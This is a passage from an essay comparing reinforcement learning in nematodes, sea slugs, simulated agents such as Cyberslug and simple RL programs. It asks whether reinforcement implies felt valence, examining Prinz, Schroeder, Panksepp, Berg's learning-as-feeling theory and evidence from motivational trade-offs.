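No part of this network represents an expected shock or subtracts it from the real one. The result depends on timing and fatigue, much as in Hawkins and Kandel's explanation of why extra shocks weaken conditioning. The network also produces second-order conditioning, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule fails to predict. Under that rule, if A has a strength of 0.97 and B precedes it without a shock, the outcome is 0 and B's strength should change by 0.3 × (0 − 0.97) = −0.29, making B a sign that no shock is coming. Hawkins and three colleagues reported in 1998 that the gill-withdrawal reflex shows second-order conditioning, in a preparation consisting of little more than the mantle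 organs and one ganglion. Extinguishing the response to the first cue also extinguished the response to the second, which suggests that the second depended on a link to the first. Temporal-difference learning also produces second-order conditioning, because the jump in prediction when A arrives acts as a reward.

The mechanism in rabbits is different again. A rabbit can learn to blink at a tone that precedes a stimulus to the eye, and Raymond and colleagues describe evidence that the trained cerebellum then inhibits the pathway that carries the eye stimulus. Preventing that inhibition during the joint trials let the rabbits learn about the second cue. The inhibition comes close to physically subtracting the predicted stimulus from the actual one. No one has yet shown that blocking in a whole *Aplysia* works by the fatigue the model assumes.

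### Programs that act

The Rescorla-Wagner rule learns about cues and does nothing. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that also selects actions and adjusts its later selections according to the reward that follows. A very small one could imitate the feeding slug. Give it two actions, ingest and reject, each with a stored value that starts at zero, and let it select ingestion with probability

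P(ingest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of ingest − value of reject))

The learner begins with a 50 percent probability of ingesting. Each time it ingests and receives a reward of 1, it moves the value of ingestion 30 percent of the way toward 1. After three such rewards, that value is 0.66 and the probability of ingestion is 66 percent. A yoked copy, rewarded at times unrelated to its actions, raises both values about equally and stays near 50 percent. The rewarded and yoked slugs in the nerve-stimulation experiment differed in the same way.

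The inner workings match less well. The program stops learning once it fully predicts the reward. The proposed sequence in B51 has no term for an expected reward, so each pairing should have a similar effect until the chemistry reaches some limit. An experimenter could test whether a predicted reward would still change B51.

Harry Klopf, whose work in the 1970s helped to inspire Sutton and Barto, proposed in *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982) that a reward-seeking brain is made of neurons that each seek reward. In his account, each neuron treats excitation as reward and inhibition as punishment. When a neuron fires, the synapses that contributed can change for a short time afterward. If more excitation follows in that time, the excitatory synapses among them strengthen, which makes the neuron more likely to fire in similar circumstances.

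As Klopf supposed, B51's recent activity leaves it briefly open to change. But the reward in the dish was dopamine, a signal from other cells, and the excitability of the whole neuron changed. Excitation without prompt dopamine was not enough to produce this change. The word "hedonistic" suggests pleasure, but the theory uses only functional valence. A later version that Klopf published in 1988 reproduced blocking and second-order conditioning from changes in signal strength alone.

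### A simulated slug with an appetite

The programs above have no needs. Their rewards have the same value on every trial, whereas food matters to an animal because it can run short. Rhanor Gillette's group at the University of Illinois built hunger into a program based on the predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea californica*.

Hunger largely determines how this slug treats other animals. According to *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision* (Hirayama, Catanho and colleagues, 2012), a very hungry slug will attack mildly noxious stimuli such as acidic seawater. A full slug turns away from food, and a moderately hungry slug avoids a weak food stimulus but attacks a strong one. The slug can also learn to associate odours with good or bad consequences.

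Much of this hunger state persists after experimenters remove the nervous system from the body. In 25 preparations, the feeding nerves of hungrier donors produced more frequent bursts. Stimulating a sensory nerve made the isolated nervous system produce the motor signals for a turn, toward the stimulus if the donor had been hungry and away from it if not. Driving a single neuron that commands feeding could switch an avoidance turn into an approach turn, and silencing that neuron switched the turn back. Avoidance therefore seems to be the default, and activity in the feeding network overrides it. Serotonin may carry some of the hunger state, since its level in certain feeding neurons varies more than fourfold with how full the slug is.

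Hirayama and colleagues turned these relations into a few equations and a simulated predator called Cyberslug, whose 2018 version appears in *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation*. The program combines the nutritional signal from a prey animal with the positive and negative values it has learned for that prey's odour, labelled R+ and R−. The total, called incentive, combines with satiety to set an "appetitive state", which determines whether the simulated slug turns toward the prey or away. If an attack goes badly, R− for that odour rises. A hungry Cyberslug may still attack the same prey later, which makes its behaviour look like a motivational trade-off between food and harm.

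The learning part of the model is the least well supported. The switch from avoidance to approach is based on recordings, but Hirayama and colleagues wrote that they had to postulate the "Reward" pathways, which assign values to odours, to account for odour learning. They named serotonin and dopamine neurons as candidates. The programmers also tuned the constants over many trials until the agent behaved suitably. Cyberslug is thus good evidence that these few relations are enough to produce such choices, but much weaker evidence that the slug itself learns this way.

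Its successor, ASIMOV, which Ekaterina Gribkova, Marianne Catanho and Gillette published in 2020, makes the effect of a reward fade with repetition. When the simulated sea contains an intensely rewarding "drug", the agent goes through cycles of pursuit and withdrawal. The paper compares this pattern of behaviour to the behaviour seen in addiction.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (2026), by Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington, is a deliberate warning about what can go wrong when researchers try to avoid these guesses by starting from the connectome and letting the behaviour emerge. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton's team posted the paper two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling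 a virtual fly.

Brunton's team built a network from the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and connected it to a simulated fruit fly. The worm has no legs, so nothing in its wiring corresponds to walking. The team placed an ordinary artificial neural network between the worm network and the fly's joints. They kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to adjust the added network until the simulated fly walked with movements that matched a real fly's.

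The paper argues that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning took place in the artificial part. That is plausible, but the team did not test it, and one of the eLife reviewers asked for this control. Another pointed out that worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something useful. The sphinx is meant to show that lifelike movement does not imply a faithful copy of the brain that normally produces it, and neither criticism undermines that point.

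The difficulty remains even with more realistic bodies. One of the fly models in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* has 67 body segments and reproduces rapid turns in flight, but the report describes the neural controllers in such models as relatively simple. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes a different approach and does without training.

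A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what matters for learning, including the peptides that carry the worm's hunger signal and speed its forgetting. A model with fixed wiring could crawl realistically and still be unable to learn to associate butanone with hunger.

### Side by side

The equations and the animals are most alike in what they learn and differ most in why the outcome matters. The programmer sets λ, and the equation runs equally well whether every outcome is a shock or a meal. A worm that is bad at learning where to find food may starve. Cyberslug falls in between, because its satiety variable affects its behavior, but the program keeps running however low the variable falls. Some theories of feeling treat this difference as decisive, while others ignore it.

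The animals also learn in less uniform ways than the programs. A Rescorla-Wagner learner applies one rule to every cue, while the worm uses partly separate signals for hunger and infection, and in the slug, two kinds of food learning change B51 in opposite directions. The small agent in the table is the two-action program described above.

| | Worm | *Aplysia* | Rescorla-Wagner learner | Small reinforcement-learning agent |
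|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reinforcement signal | Several signals inside the body, including INS-1 for hunger and probably serotonin for infection | Mainly serotonin after a shock and dopamine after food | An outcome value that the programmer supplies | A reward value that the programmer supplies |
| Storage | Changes in sensory neurons and interneurons | Changes in synapses and in the excitability of neurons such as B51 | One number for each cue | One number for each action |
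| Bodily need | Must eat and avoid infection to survive | Must eat and avoid injury to survive | None | None, unless the programmer adds a variable such as satiety |
| Persistence of state | Memories last from hours to at least a day; hunger changes behaviour between trials | Memories last from minutes to weeks; a shock also raises responses in general | Strengths stay fixed until the next trial | Values stay fixed until the next reward; no moods or hunger |
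| Generality | Smells, tastes and places, through partly separate routes | Touches, smells, places and its own bites | Any cue the programmer lists, but no actions | Any action the programmer lists, but no cues in this version |

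## If reinforcement defined valence, would worms, slugs and small programs have feelings?

The two-action program uses a few lines of arithmetic to learn to ingest. If being reinforced is enough to have feelings, then the program, the worm and the slug all have them. Few of the writers who tie valence to reinforcement accept that conclusion. Some mean a kind of valence that can exist without feeling, and others treat reinforcement only as evidence of feeling.

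### Inner reinforcers

In *Gut reactions* (2004), the philosopher Jesse Prinz rejects two accounts of what makes fear a negative emotion and joy a positive one. The first is that fear is unpleasant and joy is pleasant. He thinks there can be unconscious states very like fear, and that these are negative even though nobody feels them. The second is that negative emotions make people avoid things and positive emotions make people approach them. He objects that anger makes people move toward its target, and that someone enjoying music has no urge to get closer to it.

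He proposes that the brain attaches one of two labels, which he calls inner reinforcers, to its representations of stimuli. The positive label works as a command to get more of whatever is happening, and the negative label as a command to get less. Food and pain have their labels from birth, while other stimuli acquire them through conditioning. For example, a person who sits through a dull film stores the negative label with the memory, which makes the director's next film less appealing.

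This is in effect a definition of functional valence, and Prinz denies that the labels have any feel of their own. When he mentally subtracts the bodily feelings of disgust, grief and betrayal, he finds that no common unpleasantness remains. Morphine is a difficult case for him because patients report that they still have the pain but do not mind it, as if the drug had removed a separate feeling of badness. He replies that the drug may instead remove anxiety, which has its own bodily feelings. He admits that introspection is weak evidence. But if he is right, INS-1 in the worm or dopamine in the slug could act as an inner reinforcer without the animal feeling anything.

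A similar theory, which Barlassina developed with Max Khan Hayward and summarises in *Valence* (2021), is meant to explain feeling. It holds that a mental state feels good because its content is the command "More of me!" and bad because its content is "Less of me!" The command is about the state itself, whereas for Prinz it is about the film or the food. Dopamine makes B51 easier to fire, but we would need a further argument to show that this gives the slug a mental state whose content is such a command.

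### Reward without pleasure

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder separates reward from pleasure in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Tan explains in *Can machines have desires?* that, on Schroeder's view, an outcome is a reward for a creature if representing it causes a learning signal, which then changes the creature's dispositions. Rewards usually also change behaviour and give pleasure, but neither effect makes them rewards. Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers cannot move but delight in sunshine, so reward does not seem to need behaviour. In one experiment, heroin users worked for morphine doses they rated as worthless, which suggests that reward does not need pleasure either.

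Tan illustrates the learning signal with an experiment that Bao, Chan and Merzenich published in 2001. They played rats a tone and then stimulated the part of the midbrain that releases dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process the tone's frequency better, but not when a drug blocked its dopamine receptors.

Schroeder's identity claim is therefore about reward and desire. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to treat it as a reward. Tan concludes that some reinforcement-learning programs can plausibly have desires, and finds this easier to believe because the theory does not require desire to involve consciousness. Schroeder has a separate account of pleasure. According to *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, he holds that a creature is pleased only if it represents its desires, taken together, as better satisfied than it had expected. The known steps in B51 include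 no comparison with an expectation. If both accounts are right, a slug could have rewards without ever being pleased.

### Working for a pulse of current

The case for linking reward to feeling in animals owes much to an accident in the 1950s. James Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in the brain of a rat in an open enclosure. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported on rats that could give themselves the current. These rats pressed a lever repeatedly for only a brief pulse, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes. Some of Olds's rats later pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's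 *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

These results do not mention feeling, and a behaviourist can leave it out. Schlinger (2015), in *Behavior analysis and behavioral neuroscience*, simply describes the current as a powerful reinforcer. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), argues that it shows much more when combined with other evidence:

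1. Current at certain sites deep in the brain makes mammals act as if enraged, afraid, playful or eager.
2. The animals will learn to turn on the current at some of these sites and to escape it at others.
3. The sites lie in corresponding, inherited regions in every mammal tested.
4. The emotional behaviour survives when surgeons remove the neocortex early in life, so it does not depend on the part of the brain that differs most between people and rats.
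5. People who receive current at comparable sites report strong feelings, which generally match the behaviour seen in animals.
6. So other mammals very probably have such feelings too.

This is an inference from evidence, mainly from human reports that connect particular brain sites with feelings. Common ancestry then gives a reason to extend the connection to rats. Panksepp adds that the conclusion would be weakened if rewards and punishments in people were typically unconscious, but says that nobody has shown this. He applies the argument to all mammals and thinks it probably covers other vertebrates.

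In places Panksepp goes further, calling reinforcement as a process in the brain "just a conjecture" and suggesting that the word really names the way feelings produce lasting changes in behaviour. That would make feeling part of the definition of reinforcement. Calling the process a conjecture was also too dismissive by 2011, since Byrne's laboratory had already found changes in B51 after reward and reproduced them in a dish. Those experiments leave open whether a whole slug feels the process. Panksepp doesn't equate feeling with learning, however. He thinks that feelings from older parts of the brain drive the mechanisms of learning, which may themselves be largely unconscious.

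### The same test in snails and slugs

Snails pass a version of Olds and Milner's test. In Balaban and Maksimova's *Positive and negative brain zones in the snail* (1993), a tethered snail could stimulate its own brain by pushing the end of a rod. It pushed more often when the current went to the mesocerebrum, an area that helps control sexual behaviour. The snail did not repeat the push when the current went to the parietal ganglion, which contains giant cells that control avoidance.

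Current in the mesocerebrum seems to reinforce a snail's movements, not just trigger them. *Reinforcing effect of stimulation of the mesocerebral region of the brain* (Maksimova and Balaban, 1992) describes a control that used the spontaneous opening and closing of the mantle cavity in a partly dissected snail. The snail made a movement more often when current followed it, and less often when current followed its absence. A current that merely triggered the movement should not have reduced it.

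The sea slug *Aplysia* also meets the reinforcement criterion, since slugs bit more when a burst of current in the oesophageal nerve followed each bite. If pressing a lever for current shows that a rat feels pleasure, does biting for current show that a slug does too?

Electrical reward shows much less about feeling in slugs than in rats, because most of the argument about rats does not apply to slugs. People have no mesocerebrum and no oesophageal nerve like the slug's, so no human report connects activity there with a feeling. Without such reports, the current is just another effective reward, and it adds little to the evidence from food. The current was designed to imitate the signal that food produces, so the two are not independent evidence for feeling.

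Panksepp could reply that his argument requires the same circuits to generate emotional behaviour as well as support learning from electrical current. The snail's two areas come closer to meeting this requirement than the slug's nerve, since one helps control courtship and the other avoidance. But he would also need to show that snail courtship is emotional in the relevant sense.

He could also appeal to shared chemistry. In *Drug-sensitive reward in crayfish*, a review of work on invertebrates, Huber, Panksepp and colleagues (2011) describe crayfish that received cocaine, amphetamine or morphine in one part of a tank and later preferred to be there. Repeated injections of salt water extinguished the preference for morphine's location, and another dose of morphine restored it. Huber and colleagues also note that snails will stimulate their own brains, and that receptors for dopamine and serotonin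 are older than the split between vertebrates and most other animals. They caution that the label SEEKING, Panksepp's name for the emotional system that produces curiosity and pursuit in mammals, may not fully apply to invertebrates.

Shared chemistry makes it more likely that reward learning in slugs and mammals has a common origin, but it is weaker evidence of feeling. Even within the worm, serotonin has different functions in different cells, so finding a familiar molecule does not show what it is doing. Panksepp's inference therefore strongly supports feeling in rats but only slightly supports it in *Aplysia*.

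### Learning as feeling

Cameron Berg's *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that felt valence is goal-relative prediction error. This error measures whether an outcome took a system toward or away from its goal, and the system uses it to change its later behaviour. On this view, learning and feeling are the same process, seen from outside and inside respectively. This is an identity claim, like the claim that heat is molecular motion.

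According to Berg, a thermostat compares the temperature with a target but does not feel cold, because an engineer fixed its response in advance and it never learns. A simple reinforcement-learning agent does learn, so in Berg's theory it has a minimal consciousness comparable to that of simple organisms. Berg also applies the theory to large neural networks, whose training would involve an enormous number of feelings, most of them negative.

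Suppose the two-action program ingests three times and receives a reward of 1 each time. Its errors are 1, 0.7 and 0.49. If it ingests a fourth time and receives no reward, the error is −0.66. On the simplest reading of the theory, the program would feel pleasure that fades with repetition, then disappointment.

But Berg also says that a fully expected penalty can feel bad, because the agent has still missed its goal. Suppose the penalty is −1 and the agent predicted exactly that. The temporal-difference error when it arrives is −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0, so there is nothing to learn. If the agent still feels bad, the feeling must come from comparing the outcome with the goal, and cannot be the error that drives learning. But the theory excludes the thermostat on the grounds that feeling is the signal that drives learning, so Berg has to give up either that claim or the claim that a fully expected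 penalty can feel bad.

Comparing outcomes with a goal raises a separate problem in a program, where the line between reward and penalty can be arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from every reward and every stored value in the two-action learner leaves its errors and choices unchanged, but a reward of 1 becomes 0, and a reward of 0 becomes a penalty of 1. If expected penalties feel bad, the altered program suffers where the original does not, although both learn and act identically. A worm's goals are less arbitrary because the worm can starve.

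### Does a sign have to be felt?

Berg first argues that learning needs a direction as well as a size. A loss of 0.3 measures how wrong a program was but doesn't show which way to adjust its settings. The program needs a signed quantity, the gradient, to determine that. Berg holds that nobody can coherently separate the sign from its felt quality.

The sign of a gradient shows which way to correct a setting, but not whether things are going well or badly. Suppose a program has a single setting, w, and its loss is (w − 1)², so that 1 is the best value. At w = 1.5 the loss is 0.25 and the gradient is +1, so the program should lower w. At w = 0.5 the outcome is equally bad, with a loss of 0.25, but the gradient is −1, so the program should raise w.

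The same difference appears in the neuron B51. Food has positive functional valence in both operant and classical conditioning, but B51 becomes easier to fire after operant conditioning and harder to fire after classical conditioning, probably because dopamine acts with different molecules in each. If each change in the cell carried its own felt valence, a rewarded slug would feel good in one procedure and bad in the other.

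In the worm, INS-1 helps weaken the attraction of butanone after hunger, and a partly separate pathway strengthens it after food. Because each pathway changes the attraction in one direction, the worm does not need a single number that can be positive or negative.

Berg can accept all this and say that the molecules are the feeling, seen from outside, and the chemistry doesn't rule that out. But the argument was supposed to show that an unfelt sign could not direct learning, and these mechanisms explain the direction of learning without settling whether anything is felt. Learning needs directional information, but concluding that this information is felt requires a separate premise.

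Berg argues that signed evaluation without feeling makes no sense, because describing a system as registering a bad outcome, moving away from it and learning to avoid it already describes negative valence. That is true of functional valence, but Berg's own paper contains a counterexample for felt valence. A thermostat registers that a room is too cold and acts to warm it, but feels nothing. The two-action program with its learning rate set to zero is another counterexample, since it would keep computing the same errors without learning from them. If signed evaluation without feeling makes sense in these cases, connecting the signal to a learning rule does not obviously change that.

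### The comparison with heat

The other argument is an inference to the best explanation. Scientists treat heat and molecular motion as one thing, rather than two that happen to go together, because one thing explains everything they observe. Berg argues that evaluation and feeling are also one thing, since both can be positive or negative, vary in strength and relate to goals.

Human evidence gives this some support. In an experiment by Bingel and colleagues, volunteers received the same painful heat and the same dose of the painkiller remifentanil throughout. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, while expecting the pain to get worse eliminated it. A model of momentary happiness based on recent expectations and prediction errors also fit data from more than 18,000 people.

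Other evidence is less clear. Berg points out that damage to the insular cortex, which compares predicted with actual states of the body, impairs feeling. But Panksepp quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's report that patients who have lost the whole insula on both sides still feel pain and pleasure. So the insula may contribute to feeling without being the source of all of it. Berg also leaves open whether the pleasure of consuming something involves goal-relative evaluation. If it does not, some felt valence exists without the process that is supposed to be identical to it.

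Even if evaluation and reported feeling matched perfectly in people, that would not show that they are the same thing in worms. Every person who reports a feeling has a large brain in which many areas share information, and a body that the brain regulates. The human evidence therefore fits two claims equally well: that evaluation is feeling, and that evaluation is felt only in a brain organised like that. These claims have different implications for the worm and the isolated B51 neuron, but nobody has an independent measure of feeling in either. Heat was different, because people could feel and measure it in the same objects whose molecules they were theorising about.

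Berg's proposed tests have the same limitation. One is to find a system's internal signal for good and bad, reverse its sign, and see whether learning and reported feelings reverse together. A worm's learning could reverse, but a worm can't report feelings.

### The liberalism objection

Against Berg, the liberalism objection runs:

1. If felt valence is the same thing as learning from goal-relative error, then every system that learns in this way has felt valence.
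2. The two-action program learns in this way.
3. The two-action program has no felt valence.
4. So felt valence is not the same thing as learning from goal-relative error.

The argument is valid. If we replace goal-relative error with reinforcement, it works equally well against the claim that reinforcement requires felt valence. It does not apply to Prinz's view, in which inner reinforcers need no feeling, or to Schroeder's account of reward. Someone might object that a program has no real goals, which would make the second premise false, but Berg cannot easily make that objection while calling simple agents minimally conscious.

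That leaves the third premise, which Berg rejects. Berg replies that people once found it odd to call insects intelligent, and many now do so in a minimal sense. On this view, people may resist minimal consciousness only because they confuse having an experience with being aware of oneself as having it. The reply is consistent and shows that the third premise is mostly intuition, but it gives no positive reason to think that the program feels anything. Intelligence is also a poor comparison, because an observer can see an insect solve a problem but can't see it have an experience.

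Another reply is to narrow the definition by adding a condition that the program fails. Which systems remain depends on the condition:

| Condition for feeling | Newly excluded | Still included |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns from its evaluations | Thermostat; program with its learning rate set to zero | Rescorla-Wagner learner, two-action program, Cyberslug, worm, *Aplysia* |
| It also learns which actions to take | Rescorla-Wagner learner | Two-action program, Cyberslug, *Aplysia*; the worm less clearly |
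| Its survival also depends on the outcomes | Two-action program, Cyberslug | *Aplysia*; perhaps the worm |

Any extra condition for reinforcement to count as felt needs some support beyond giving the desired answer. Requiring that the system must keep itself alive has some appeal, since pain and hunger in people are closely tied to survival, but it is not obvious why the same learning would be felt only in a system that can starve. Other writers require a kind of learning that is more open-ended than a change in one response.

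If the two-action program is reinforced but fails the extra condition, then reinforcement can happen without felt valence. The narrower theory may still be a good account of feeling, but its defenders would have to give up the claim that reinforcement as such requires feeling, which they may not want to do. They could keep that claim only by adding the condition to the definition of reinforcement too, so that the program's process no longer counts as reinforcement.

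The remaining reply is to drop the definition and treat reinforcement as evidence of felt valence. Panksepp's argument about mammals works best in this form. But learning as simple as the two-action program's is then only weak evidence without other support, such as the human reports.

### Why the animals cannot decide the matter

Evidence that the worm learns does not settle whether learning is feeling. A critic of Berg can argue that the worm learns by reinforcement and feels nothing, so learning cannot be feeling. Berg can reply that learning is feeling and the worm learns, so the worm feels. Both arguments are valid, and both use the premise that the worm learns. The experiments on INS-1, EGL-4 and AWC support that shared premise, so they don't favor either argument. The same is true of the experiments on *Aplysia* and dopamine.

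A critic who uses the nematode or the sea slug as a counterexample needs a reason to think the animal feels nothing, and that reason can't already assume that reinforcement and valence are different things. Saying that the animal's learning is only chemistry doesn't meet this requirement.

Suppose a reader gives Berg's identity a 10 percent chance of being true and is certain that the worm learns in the way the identity requires. The reader can then be at most 90 percent confident that the worm feels nothing. Evidence that feeling depends on some structure or ability the worm lacks could raise that limit, because it would also count against the identity, but a more detailed account of how the worm learns would not.

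## Do we know that worms and sea slugs feel nothing?

Much of the debate about whether worms feel anything concerns motivational trade-offs, in which an animal puts up with something harmful to get something good. Researchers looking for signs of pain in crabs and insects have often relied on these trade-offs. Nematodes make them too, so either nematodes may feel something or trade-offs are weaker evidence than they seemed.

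### Crossing a barrier to reach food

In one experiment, worms must cross a strip of copper ions, which harm them, to reach diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. Other experiments use a barrier of concentrated fructose, which threatens to dry the worms out. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, explain that worms are more likely to cross when the smell is stronger or the barrier weaker. Worms that have gone a few hours without food cross more readily, and earlier encounters with harmful stimuli or infectious bacteria also affect whether worms cross.

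The mechanism for the fructose barrier is fairly clear:

1. The two AWA neurons detect diacetyl and favour moving forward.
2. The ASH neurons detect fructose and favour reversing.
3. Both signals reach neurons further along, which in effect add them up, giving each a different weight.
4. In a well-fed worm, an interneuron called RIM releases tyramine, a chemical relative of noradrenaline. Tyramine strengthens the signal from ASH, so ASH and RIM form a feedback loop.
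5. Hunger suppresses this loop. The fructose then has less effect, and the worm is more likely to keep going.

To see how this produces a trade-off, suppose diacetyl pushes the worm forward with a strength of 6 and fructose pushes it back with a strength of 5. If the tyramine loop multiplies the fructose signal by 1.5 in a well-fed worm, the total is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, and the worm turns back. Without the loop, the total is 6 − 5 = +1, and the worm crosses. Real worms are less predictable, so the total would only make crossing more or less likely.

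Some of these choices need just three neurons, two that sense the competing stimuli and one that receives both signals. Because only two pairs of neurons, AWA and AWC, guide worms toward airborne smells, one smell can interfere with the detection of another. Worms then make choices that break the rules of rational choice theory, though other animals also do this in many situations.

### Pleasure as a common currency

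Well before the worm experiments, Michel Cabanac gave a reason to connect trade-offs with feeling. An animal choosing between warmth and food has to compare two things that have little physically in common, and Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure provide a common currency. On this view, a rat feeding in the cold keeps eating as long as the experience feels good on balance.

He and his colleagues tested the idea on rats. When the rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food, they ate larger meals less often. In a later experiment, Balasko and Cabanac put a sweetened drink at the end of a tunnel and varied the sweetness and the temperature. Each small increase in sweetness or warmth made thirsty rats drink a little more, and the experimenters could predict from the results how much a rat would drink at a new combination. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure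 states?* (2024) also cites experiments in which people balanced cold against exertion, sweetness against sourness, and money against cold.

The smooth change suggests that the rats were weighing one thing against the other. In much earlier experiments with electric shocks, rats seemed to disregard one of the two once the other passed a certain level. But weighing requires only a common scale, and the worm has one that doesn't obviously require feeling. Diacetyl and fructose both act on the same few neurons, so a stronger smell can compensate for a stronger barrier. Cyberslug, the simulated predator, makes a similar trade-off using a number in a computer's memory. In both cases the common scale is functional valence, and it would take a further argument to show that this valence is felt.

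Simon Brown doubts that pain works as a currency for comparing options, even in people. Someone who has just stubbed a toe may find it hard to think about anything else, which makes it harder to compare options carefully. Pain makes people worse at distinguishing high from low tones and at remembering a letter shown two steps earlier. It also makes them take more risks and prefer immediate rewards.

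Brown and Birch suggest, as a possible reply, that animals may have an older way of deciding, in which feelings drive behaviour directly. Pain would force a rat to attend to the cold, and more strongly as the cold got worse. This could produce trade-offs without the animal calmly comparing its options, but so could two unfelt signals competing for control. The reply therefore leaves room for feeling to play a role in trade-offs, but it doesn't make them a good test for feeling.

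### Assuming that the worm feels nothing

In *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, Irvine (2020) assumes that worms feel no pain and asks which of 14 proposed signs of pain they show anyway. On that assumption, a sign that worms show cannot by itself distinguish pain from nociception, the unfelt detection of harmful stimuli.

Many of the signs fail this test. Morphine makes worms less likely to avoid harmful heat, and their own opioids weaken their responses to harmful stimuli when food is nearby. Worms also have physiological stress responses and form a lasting aversion to a smell paired with acid. Simple trade-offs fail because of the copper barrier. Irvine accepts only one sign without qualification, learning to avoid a particular place. She accepts several others only if the behaviour involves flexible learning or combines many kinds of information.

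This is a sensible way to find weak tests, but it can't support premise 2, because it assumes that premise for the worm. Irvine admits that the assumption "may simply be question begging". Her main reasons for it are the worm's 302 neurons and, in her view, its lack of centralised processing, although she also doubts that neuron counts determine consciousness in any simple way. The lack of centralised processing is debatable, because about 180 of the neurons cluster around the worm's throat, and the interneurons there combine information from several senses.

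In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein gave a more specific reason for excluding nematodes. They argue that an animal has experience if its nervous system builds a unified model of its body moving through space. Insects seem to qualify, since a fly's brain tracks which way the fly is facing as it turns. On their account, a hungry worm only moves around more, at random. It responds to the smells and tastes that reach it but cannot head straight back to where it found food before.

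However, worms do return to the arm of a T-shaped maze where they used to find food. In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) take this to show that worms use sensory maps, and conclude that Barron and Klein ought to accept them as conscious. But a worm could also find the right arm by repeating a turn, so returning to it doesn't establish that the worm has a map. Starting trained worms from the opposite side of the junction would help distinguish the two explanations. A worm with a map should still go to where the food was, while a worm repeating its turn should go the other way.

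Even if worms have no spatial model, it is unclear whether this shows that they feel nothing. Becerra, Calixto and Orio (2023), in *The Conscious Nematode*, point out that fruit-fly larvae search much as worms do, with straight runs and changes of direction. If this kind of searching rules out consciousness in worms, it seems to rule it out in larvae too, even though many of the same theorists consider fruit flies conscious. Barron and Klein could accept that larvae are not conscious and say that a fly becomes conscious only as its brain matures. They would still need to show that experience requires a spatial model, since such a model might be just one of several things that can produce it.

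### A trade-off traced to five kinds of neuron

Zalucki and colleagues start from the opposite assumption to Irvine's, that worms are sentient. They then look for the circuit that would have to produce the feeling and ask whether it plausibly could. They focus on the worm's response to octanol, a chemical it avoids. A worm on food stops soon after meeting dilute octanol, backs up briefly and then moves forward again to feed. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, then makes a long reversal and searches in another direction. Zalucki and colleagues interpret the hungry worm's delay as putting up with octanol in the hope of finding food.

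They trace this response to five kinds of neuron, each of which comes as a left and right pair:

- ASH detects octanol. Worms without it ignore dilute octanol, whether or not they are hungry.
- AWC responds to food smells and affects how soon the worm reverses and for how long.
- AIB combines the signals from ASH and AWC.
- RIM makes the response more variable, and less like a fixed reflex.
- AVA drives backward movement. Silencing it prevents reversals.

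Zalucki and colleagues call this circuit necessary and sufficient for the trade-off, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They assembled it from separate experiments, and nobody had selectively tested what RIM and AVA do in the response to octanol. Worms without RIM can still make long reversals. The results for AIB also seem to conflict, since killing it makes hungry worms respond as quickly as fed ones, while reducing its activity makes fed worms respond as slowly as hungry ones.

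The circuit also leaves out part of the hunger signal. NSM, a pair of neurons in the throat, releases serotonin when a worm is eating, and worms without this serotonin behave on food as if there were no food. In hungry worms, octopamine and tyramine counteract serotonin's effect on ASH. Tyramine therefore weakens ASH's influence in this response, although it strengthens that influence at the fructose barrier. The five kinds of neuron may be enough to turn the signals into movement, but the worm needs other cells to make the response depend on hunger.

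Zalucki and colleagues next compare the circuit with parts of the mammalian nervous system. In a cat's spinal cord, neurons that detect muscle stretch connect to two successive groups of interneurons, but can also bypass the first group and reach the second directly, much as ASH does. The retina and the primary visual cortex also have several layers of connected cells. Zalucki and colleagues argue that none of these structures produces experience by itself. For instance, electrical stimulation of other visual areas can make a person see flashes of light even when the primary visual cortex is damaged. They conclude that the worm's similar circuit probably doesn't produce experience either.

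The resemblance is too general to support much of this conclusion. The higher visual areas, where Zalucki and colleagues think visual experience arises, have the same basic layered structure as the primary visual cortex. If that structure were good evidence against feeling, it would count against those areas too. A more useful comparison would focus on what differs between them, and Zalucki and colleagues mention one possibility. In the mammalian visual pathway, more connections run back toward the senses than forward, but in the worm, about 45 percent of the stable connections run forward and about 20 percent run back. If experience depends on extensive feedback, this is some evidence that the worm has none.

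We can also infer little about the rest of an animal from a simple circuit for one behaviour. Reflex circuits in a person's spinal cord are no evidence that the person feels nothing. If the worm feels anything when it responds to octanol, the feeling might depend on a larger part of its nervous system than those ten cells.

### Counting markers

Researchers who cannot ask an animal how it feels often look for several markers of sentience at once. Andrew Crump and colleagues proposed eight in 2022, which Irvine lists in a commentary on their work. Zalucki and colleagues credit the worm with five:

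| Marker | Does the worm have it? |
|---|---|
| Nociception | Yes; it detects harmful chemicals, heat and touch |
| Sensory integration | Yes; its interneurons combine different senses |
| Integrated nociception | Not credited |
| Effects of painkillers, whether from the body or given as drugs | Yes; opioids weaken its avoidance |
| Motivational trade-offs | Yes; it crosses copper and fructose barriers |
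| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Not credited |
| Associative learning | Yes |
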